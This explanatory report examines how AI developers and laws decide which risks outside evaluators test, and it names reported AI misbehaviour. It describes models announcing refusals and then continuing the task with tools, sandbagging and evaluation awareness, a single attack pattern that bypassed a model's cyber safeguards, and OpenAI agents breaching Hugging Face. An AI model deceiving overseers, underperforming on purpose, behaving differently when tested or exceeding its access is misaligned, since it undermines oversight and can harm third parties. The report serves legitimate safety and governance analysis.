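# How AI developers choose which risks external evaluators examine

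## What external evaluation of an AI model is

In an external evaluation of an AI model, an organisation or expert outside the company that built the model tests it or reviews the company's evidence about it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their own tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but they also bring in outsiders for specialist knowledge, different methods and a check on their conclusions. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023.

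No law requires external evaluations of AI models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI do commit to commissioning them, provided they can find qualified assessors. In most cases, then, the developer decides which outsiders see a model and what they look for.

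### System cards, safety frameworks and the timing of tests

Readers usually learn about this testing from a system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, reports a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour roughly half as many times as its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is known as evaluation awareness. System cards tend to give less space to outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found that the cards often omit the evaluators' methods and sometimes do not name the evaluators.

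A frontier safety framework is a policy published by a developer of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. In it, the developer names the severe risks it tracks and sets out what it will do at each level of capability. Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

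Developers' internal teams generally apply these policies in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. They first measure whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add protections and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute to either stage.

External evaluators can also test a model at different stages. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that it gave assessors early checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model) of its o3 model and later the final launch candidates. A commissioned evaluation of this kind, which the developer requests or agrees to, takes place before release and can still change what is released. Uncommissioned evaluations, which outsiders run on their own initiative, usually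 take place after release and rely on the same access as any customer. Protections and usage limits on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do, and anything dangerous that a tester finds is already available to the public. Some developers have begun to arrange embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems and staff.

### Who the evaluators are

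Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some American developers' models before release. CAISI, then under a different name, examined the cyber and biological capabilities of OpenAI's o3. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got past the protections on GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members also include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore.

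The best-known nonprofits each have a speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies autonomy. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to comply. SecureBio tests models on biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, many about why an experiment has gone wrong.

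Companies do this work too. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, assessed the cyberattack skills of OpenAI's GPT-5 and published its own account.

Developers also recruit individual experts. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request however harmful. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treats this as separate from evaluations that an outside organisation designs and runs.

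The same post describes outside assessors reviewing a developer's tests without running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outside organisations have the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results, and changed the procedure after their comments. A review like this can expose a weak argument, but the reviewers depend on data the developer produced.

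Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has a few hundred specialised staff worldwide, and most of its organisations concentrate on particular risks. A developer that hires METR and not SecureBio has therefore largely decided that outsiders will examine autonomy rather than biology.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether safeguards hold

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to draw out its full ability. A disposition evaluation measures what the model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions. Many researchers call this "propensity". A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from misusing the model.

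The three kinds of testing need different set-ups, which is the practical reason for distinguishing them. Capability testers want the model's protections switched off, good tools and a large computing budget. When UK AISI raised the budget in one of its cyber evaluations from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reasonably concludes that such a score is a lower bound on the model's capability. Safeguard testers need the protections switched on and an attacker with realistic skill and persistence. Disposition testers need a situation in which nobody is steering the model towards the bad behaviour, preferably one the model does not recognise as a test.

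The answers can differ widely even within one risk domain, such as biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an OpenAI model from June 2026. Its capability results came from versions without OpenAI's biological content filters. Sol scored above every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. It scored 68% on one of them, World-Class Bio, which asks open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" variant with no trained-in refusals on a task that involved designing genetic sequences to evade the screening used by DNA suppliers. This variant found a known but inconvenient method in the large majority of attempts, while the launch candidate refused the task.

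That refusal alone would have been misleadingly reassuring. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio ran a proper safeguard test with a mixture of harmless and high-risk biological prompts. Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

SecureBio's earlier work on GPT-5.5 raised a question about the model's tendencies, because the model would announce a refusal and then carry on. In one protein-design task, every run contained a refusal, yet in many runs the model went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. In another task, it declined and then kept using its tools, sometimes until it had finished the job. This behavior is closely related to safeguards, since a refusal is itself a protection, but no attacker had persuaded the model to continue. Counting refusals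 would have scored these runs as safe. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could break the model's protections, so their strength remained largely unknown.

A model's tendencies can also make capability tests unreliable. A model that underperforms on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, would get a biology score below its actual ability. Apollo checked GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or train the knowledge out of it. The model still scored 99.6% or higher. When Apollo read the model's written reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of those samples that the model suspected an alignment test, and none in the comparison condition. The model may therefore have answered correctly because it suspected a test. OpenAI's playbook gives detailed advice on capability and safeguard tests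 but does not settle how outsiders should evaluate tendencies.

### The coverage table

A coverage table has a row for each risk domain and a column for each of the three questions. The four domains below are examples, and a real table would have more.

| Risk domain | What the model can do | What it tends to do | Whether safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | | | |
| Cyberattack | | | |
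| Loss of control | | | |
| Manipulation | | | |

Each cell names whoever tested that question in that domain. The entry should also give the model version, state whether the work was done before or after release, and label any review of the developer's own tests as a review. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio appears in the first cell of the biology row with the note "before release, filters off" and in the third with the note "after limited release". The second cell gets at most a mention of the open-ended conversations that SecureBio's scientists had with the railfree variant. A statement that outsiders had tested Sol "for biological risk before release" would therefore cover only the first cell and part of the second.

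Each row shows how much of one danger outsiders examined, and each column shows whether they asked the same question about every danger. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with privileged access mostly measure capability and, increasingly, tendencies, and that they assess protections comparatively rarely, so the right-hand column will probably have few entries. Exceptions include CAISI and UK AISI, which have worked on safeguards against biological misuse as well as on capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

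The columns fit some rows less neatly than others. For loss of control, the first question is whether a model could escape its developer's supervision if it tried, the second is whether it tries, and the third is whether monitoring would catch it. Here, the "misuse" that the safeguards must stop comes from the model itself.

An empty cell means only that no outside test is known, not that the risk is low. The developer may have tested for the risk internally, or an outsider may have tested for it but lacked permission to publish the results. The table doesn't show untested domains that nobody thought to list, so the choice of rows matters as much as the entries.

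### Scope as distinct from access, time and publication

The rest of this report is about scope, which is the set of risk domains and questions that a developer asks an evaluator to examine. In the table, an evaluator's scope is the set of cells containing its name. These cells don't show the quality of the evaluator's work, which depends partly on several other terms of the arrangement.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to a model from information about it. Access ranges from "black-box", where the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, to "white-box", where the evaluator can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Information includes training data and the developer's own test results. An evaluator may be asked to examine a risk but have too little access or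 information to reach a firm conclusion. When METR examined o3, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited information (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2026).

Time also limits what external evaluators can do. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR reports that OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that evaluators drew up for their own working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its Astra assessment. Time and scope are not entirely separate in practice, because an evaluator with too few days may have to drop part of what it planned to examine.

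Publication rights determine how much readers can learn about an evaluation. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI has released sample clauses that treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. SecureBio lets developers identify business secrets to remove from its reports but does not let them cut unfavourable findings. Most such contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a result is missing because the evaluation did not cover that risk or because the result was not published.

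Finally, scope is separate from the judgement, made after testing, of whether the results cross a threshold in the developer's framework. OpenAI made that judgement for Astra, declaring that the model had met its Critical threshold for cyberattack. An outside evaluator can supply evidence for such a decision without having any say in it.

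## Listing the risks that could be tested

The rows of a coverage table usually come from the list of risks in a developer's frontier safety framework, which the developer writes and can change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

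Regulators have begun to supply their own lists of risks. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each keep a voluntary framework and a separate compliance document explaining how the company meets new legal requirements. At both companies, the two documents list different risks. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Document | Version | Risk domains |
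|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) | May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
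| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (compliance) | In use July 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; AI sabotage and loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 1.1, July 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Malicious use, chiefly biological, chemical and cyber; loss of control |

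The version dates for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), so anyone assigning evaluators should first check whether those companies have issued newer versions.

Every document in the table covers biological and chemical weapons, and all except Anthropic's voluntary policy cover cyberattacks. Manipulation has its own entry only at Google DeepMind and in OpenAI's compliance document.

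### How a risk gets onto a developer's list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an explicit test for inclusion. OpenAI uses the name Tracked Category for a domain in which it sets capability thresholds and measures every major new model. A risk has to meet five criteria to become one:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the model's capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
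- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the process has begun.

Under the second criterion, a grave risk can stay off the main list because nobody yet knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps five such areas as Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to work on these with outside experts, but its provision for third-party capability testing mentions only Tracked Categories. This gap matters for the middle column of a coverage table, because sandbagging and undermining safeguards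 partly concern what a model tends to do.

A category's name can also cover more than its tests do. OpenAI tracks "Biological and Chemical" as one category, but it prioritises biological evaluations and uses their results as the indicator for both. An external biology test could therefore appear to cover chemical risks that no external evaluator had tested. Listing biological and chemical risks in separate rows would prevent this.

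Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher bar for what counts as catastrophic, with examples such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, based on the kind of help a model could give. The first covers a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon. The second covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. An evaluator needs different tasks and different human comparisons for each threshold, so these too should have separate rows.

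The policy's other two thresholds are about AI systems themselves. One covers systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The other covers systems that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI, although Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. Cyberattack has no threshold in this policy, but Anthropic assesses it under its less well-known Frontier Compliance Framework, so a full list of risks has to draw on both documents.

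OpenAI's two documents differ in a similar way. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European requirements. It sets the bar for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths in OpenAI's voluntary framework. It also adds harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control.

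A developer may list a risk without having a settled way to test it. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has published no capability tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand, since an influence operation is a pattern of use across many accounts and messages. This argument is fair for influence operations but less convincing for persuasion, which researchers can measure before release by checking whether people change their minds after talking to a model.

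None of these lists is good at catching dangers that nobody has thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. To address this gap, a developer could give one evaluator an open-ended brief and list it in its own row of the table.

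### What the frameworks promise about outside testing

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, third-party capability testing depends on several of the company's own decisions. Its staff first run automated evaluations and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing of a Tracked Category, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". OpenAI also decides which evaluators count as available and what is feasible before the release date. It has not committed to telling the public when these decisions rule out third-party testing.

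The wording on safeguards is similar. OpenAI will bring in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants it and high-quality testing is available, and it "may" seek such testing particularly for models above the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI commits to even less in the compliance document, where it says only that it "may solicit" outside input, which can include third-party evaluations.

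Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and its precautions. Its main commitment is that these reports will include evaluations of capability and alignment "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". It does not specify which threats outsiders will test, how often, or who judges what is appropriate. Anthropic also promises to publish its criteria for deciding which threats to assess, so readers can at least challenge its choices.

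Anthropic makes a firmer promise about external review of the reports themselves. It must obtain a review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The first condition is met only if Anthropic concludes that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to ask for a review at any time.

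Once a review begins, its terms are fairly strong. Each section of the report goes to at least one reviewer almost unredacted, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential. But they judge Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, and the policy does not provide for them to test the model, so a coverage table should list them only as reviewers.

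Wording of this kind is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. The researchers scored the companies' written commitments, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A low score doesn't mean that a company tests little. OpenAI's use of SecureBio, Apollo and others goes well beyond what its framework requires.

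Some of this flexibility is reasonable because evaluators are scarce, and a company that promised an outside test of every domain might have to choose between delaying a release and hiring someone unqualified. A developer could keep the flexibility and still be accountable, for instance by publishing a reason whenever no outsider tested a listed domain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to do this in its voluntary framework.

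### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from those models' advanced capabilities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators.

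According to the Future of Life Institute, the code gives signatories a fixed list of risks that applies to every covered model and a process for finding additional risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns both into a template that a developer could adopt. The template is a useful guide to the steps, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with the code.

1. The developer lists possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An earlier version of METR's template gives examples such as damage to critical infrastructure, threats to freedom of expression and concentration of power. The developer draws on general research, data from models already in use, reports of serious incidents and information from regulators.
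2. It examines each candidate. It asks whether the risk stems from the model's advanced capabilities and whether the harm could be significant at scale. It also considers the model's tendencies and the setting in which people will use it, including the tools it has and how many users it reaches.
3. It selects the risks that qualify as systemic and takes them forward for full assessment.
4. It adds the four risks on the fixed list, whatever the earlier steps produced. These are cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

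Signatories cannot leave out manipulation because they think it unimportant, since it is on the fixed list. For risks not on the list, the open process leaves them much of that discretion. A developer that considers concentration of power and decides it isn't a systemic risk for a given model has followed the process, and no evaluator will examine that risk.

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that adequately qualified independent evaluators test the model for its systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk domain, technical experience of testing models and suitable information security. As written, the duty is much more specific than "as appropriate", because it covers all four fixed domains and any others the developer has identified.

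The appendix contains two exemptions. The first applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for a given risk. The developer compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable, looking at benchmark scores and any differences that could make the new model more dangerous. Because the developer compares each risk separately, an update that improved a model's coding might need a new external evaluation for cyber risks but not for biological ones. A flagship model with much greater abilities should rarely qualify. The exemption will matter more for the frequent smaller releases between flagships, where the developer itself decides how much change disqualifies a model.

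The second exemption applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite having started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exemption is likely to matter most in domains with the fewest evaluators. Cyberattack and biology have several established testers, including government institutes, so a developer could more credibly say it found no one to test harmful manipulation. OpenAI's own methods are also least developed in that domain.

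In METR's version, signatories must also give independent evaluators access to their most capable model versions after release, including the models' written reasoning and variants with minimal safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption also applies to this obligation. This access can uncover problems that a short pre-release test missed.

A developer could comply fully with the code and still leave much of a coverage table empty. The code requires external evaluation of each systemic risk, but it does not require external evaluators to answer all three of the table's questions about it. For example, an evaluator could be listed in the cyber row after a single capability test, even if nobody outside the company had examined the safeguards. The developer also still judges the results, since signatories set their own thresholds for acceptable risk under Measure 4.1, quoted in the Future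 of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

OpenAI presents its compliance document as the public summary of the safety framework that the code requires, yet the document describes third-party evaluation as something OpenAI "may" use. This wording is softer than the code's, but it does not cancel a signatory's commitment under Appendix 3.5. The code is therefore the better starting point for finding out what OpenAI owes outside evaluators in Europe.

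### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk by scale and by cause. The scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
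- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's compliance document paraphrases the statute too narrowly, counting only "fatalities". The statute is narrower than the European code in one important respect, because it does not list manipulation. This probably explains why OpenAI's compliance document, which serves both jurisdictions, includes manipulation and the framework that Anthropic wrote for California does not.

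SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the precautions against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could meet the second requirement by reporting that no third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require it to hire any, or to have them examine a particular risk domain.

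The law does add force to a company's promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague wording therefore protects the company legally, since a regulator would struggle to prove that it had broken a promise to use outside evaluators "as appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic have also designated their compliance documents, rather than their more detailed voluntary frameworks, as the ones subject to SB 53.

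New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law in its definition and its reliance on published frameworks. Like California's law, it lets developers choose the evaluators and domains. This approach is somewhat circular. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's AI Act, and the state laws now rely on frameworks that the companies write.

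### Disclosure, audits and required tests

A rule can mention third parties without requiring external testing. California's disclosure rule, for example, requires developers to tell the public what third parties did. Readers can use these disclosures to help fill in a coverage table, and a company may be embarrassed into having more risks tested externally, but a developer that had no external testing can comply by saying so.

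A duty to audit compliance requires a company to have an outsider check whether it kept its commitments. Anthropic voluntarily commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy, and it specifies that the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The auditor could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time without assessing whether its models can help build a weapon. If a developer's policy promises external tests only "as appropriate", the developer could pass this kind of audit without commissioning any tests.

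Neither California nor New York requires developers to have outside evaluators test particular risks. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, but not to use outside evaluators. The requirement to use them comes from the code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it.

The law therefore does not require every developer to have any particular domain tested externally. Unless one of the two exemptions applies, a company that has signed the safety chapter of the European code has committed to external tests for cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risk it identifies. A company that has not signed can leave testing in every domain to its own staff, as long as it discloses this where the law requires.

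## Assigning evaluators to risk domains

After listing risks, a developer has to decide which outsiders will examine each one and how much they will see. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum have explained in general terms when a company looks for outside help. Anthropic and OpenAI announced specific arrangements in October and November 2026, and the terms show how much the company still decides after finding a willing evaluator.

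### OpenAI's three forms of outside work

In its 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI divides the work it commissions into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing. In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to the model. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI tested for a risk and interpreted the results. In expert probing, individual specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a survey.

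Developers assign independent evaluations to organisations with deep expertise in a particular risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-horizon autonomy, scheming and deception, laboratory planning, and cyberattack. The evaluators used their own tests, such as METR's time-horizon evaluation and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Autonomy and scheming were not Tracked Categories in OpenAI's framework, so the framework alone did not determine the assignments. METR already specialised in autonomy and Apollo in scheming, and this probably mattered as much as the framework in getting those risks tested.

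Expert probing suits questions that are hard to answer with a fixed test. The specialists who tried ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on biological scenarios scored how much the models would help a novice. They also noted where the models gave usable help with a step and where they offered only a summary. The scores are informed opinion, since an expert has to imagine what a novice would do with the same answers.

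OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss because few outsiders had the equipment or skill to repeat its worst-case retraining. That retraining tested whether someone with bad intentions could bring the model to the High threshold in biology or cyberattack. OpenAI judged that a smaller independent test would probably have revealed little about the worst case. Over several weeks, it gave the reviewers records of the model's test attempts and details of the retraining, and collected their recommendations. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

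The Frontier Model Forum notes that a review of this kind cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the tests. OpenAI's argument that outsiders lack the equipment has also become less persuasive. In November 2026 the company agreed to provide Apollo with the tools and computing power for independent testing, so a developer can evidently supply that equipment. OpenAI had cited a lack of skill too, which a developer cannot supply as easily.

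OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews more widely, including for risks that no outsider yet knows how to evaluate. For these risks, a review may be the only external scrutiny available, and it is better than none. But a developer that relies on reviews for years has less reason to help anyone build an independent test.

### The Frontier Model Forum's criteria

According to the Forum's 2025 report, its member companies decide how deeply to involve outsiders based on factors such as how close a model is to a capability threshold, how the company will deploy it, whether the company has the necessary expertise, and which risks are at stake. The Forum presents these as current and emerging practices rather than standards, and its members' approaches often differ.

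How close a model is to a threshold mainly affects how deeply external evaluators examine it. The Forum suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own tests may be enough for a model far from any threshold. For a model close to or past a threshold, evaluators might also apply their own methods. Similarly, assessors who rerun a developer's tests usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision point.

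This is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but it relies on the developer's own initial measurement. If internal tests underestimate a model's biological ability, the model will look far from the threshold, and the developer will have less reason to commission the outside test that could reveal the mistake. The criterion also gives little guidance on risks that have no threshold, such as manipulation, for which OpenAI's current frameworks set no capability tiers.

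A company may also hire an outsider because it lacks expertise in an area, which the Forum calls "supplementation". A specialist might design a test for an unfamiliar field or add capacity during a busy period, and would spend less time checking the developer's safety claims. The results can be good evidence about the model, but the evaluator is doing part of the developer's own job, so the company may still need someone else to check that work.

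Used alone, this criterion would also steer external evaluators away from domains where the company has a strong team. Such a team should make fewer technical mistakes, but its members have the same stake in the release as their colleagues. Developers should therefore not treat internal strength as a reason to skip outside testing in a domain.

The case for outside help is clearer when testing requires classified knowledge, because a company may lack the data and expertise to test for certain weapons risks. Government testers can fill some of these gaps. CAISI has evaluated OpenAI's models in cyber, chemical-biological and other national-security domains, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

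### Other pressures on the choice

The Forum says few organisations can conduct rigorous, secure assessments, and developers tend to use the same ones repeatedly. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI in 2025 who had tested its models before release, OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. METR and Apollo are also among the four evaluators OpenAI chose in November 2026.

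Evaluators have their own preferences about what to study. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, but said in its report that it had not assessed the model's alignment, potential for misuse, CBRN capabilities or persuasive abilities. A developer that wanted an external assessment of those subjects needed another evaluator. Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, summarised in its *Scheming research*, covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

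These specialities can change. METR left alignment out of its GPT-5 report but has since agreed to assess it at OpenAI. Apollo has argued for outside assessments of training runs, and its new assignment includes a report on the incentives that OpenAI's training creates. Evaluators can therefore extend outside testing to new subjects from their own research agendas, if the developer agrees.

Money has a less direct influence. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, either as payment or as subsidised use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some decline it. The nonprofit research lab Transluce is taking no payment for its 2026 work at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

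Making evaluators' pay independent of their results removes the most direct incentive to please the developer. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract may still hesitate to push for examining a risk the developer would rather leave out. Evaluators that depend on developers' fees also have good reason to build expertise only in the risks developers pay them to examine. Over time, this could leave a risk domain with no qualified evaluators, even if every contract were fair.

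Security requirements rule out some evaluators who have the right knowledge. Tests of biological and cyberattack ability often require a version of the model with weakened protections, which would be especially dangerous if it leaked. OpenAI requires strict security measures before it grants this access, so a good laboratory without them may be unable to take the assignment.

Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Some information they regard as intellectual property is relevant to a model's risks, and this has led to disputes with evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If a company withholds this information, evaluators may be unable to answer questions that depend on it.

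Legal and reputational exposure can make a company either less or more willing to have a risk evaluated externally. A finding of danger creates a record that a regulator or plaintiff could use later, but commissioning an evaluation helps a company show that it takes a known problem seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued OpenAI, describing the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". At about the same time, OpenAI announced its four assessors and linked their work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

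The incidents very likely shaped the choice of evaluators, since the four assignments focus on whether OpenAI's models behave as intended. The lawsuit probably came too late to influence that choice, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised embedded assessments in September.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's arrangements of October 2026 give its evaluators very different scopes. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can assess the company's models, safety practices and risk management. SecureBio's task is only to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

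Both arrangements belong to a system of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. NDTV gives the terms.

| Tier | Scope and information | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Access similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

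SecureBio is in the first tier. METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt because Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its inspector.

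Anthropic's tiers tie an evaluator's scope to its access and publication rights, though a developer could set each one separately. An evaluator with a narrow question also needs permission to publish, so SecureBio, which looks at biological weapons, has less freedom than METR. Anthropic could instead give SecureBio a narrow question and full freedom to publish its answer.

Coverage in the table is uneven. METR has the widest scope of any external evaluator at Anthropic, but it left CBRN out of its GPT-5 work, and permission to look at everything does not give its staff expertise in biology. SecureBio has that expertise, but its assignment is to review one chapter written by Anthropic. Unless METR chooses to work on biology or Anthropic commissions separate tests, biology will get an external review but no new test of the model. Someone who read only that an outside evaluator had "employee-level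 access" could easily assume that the evaluator had run new biology tests.

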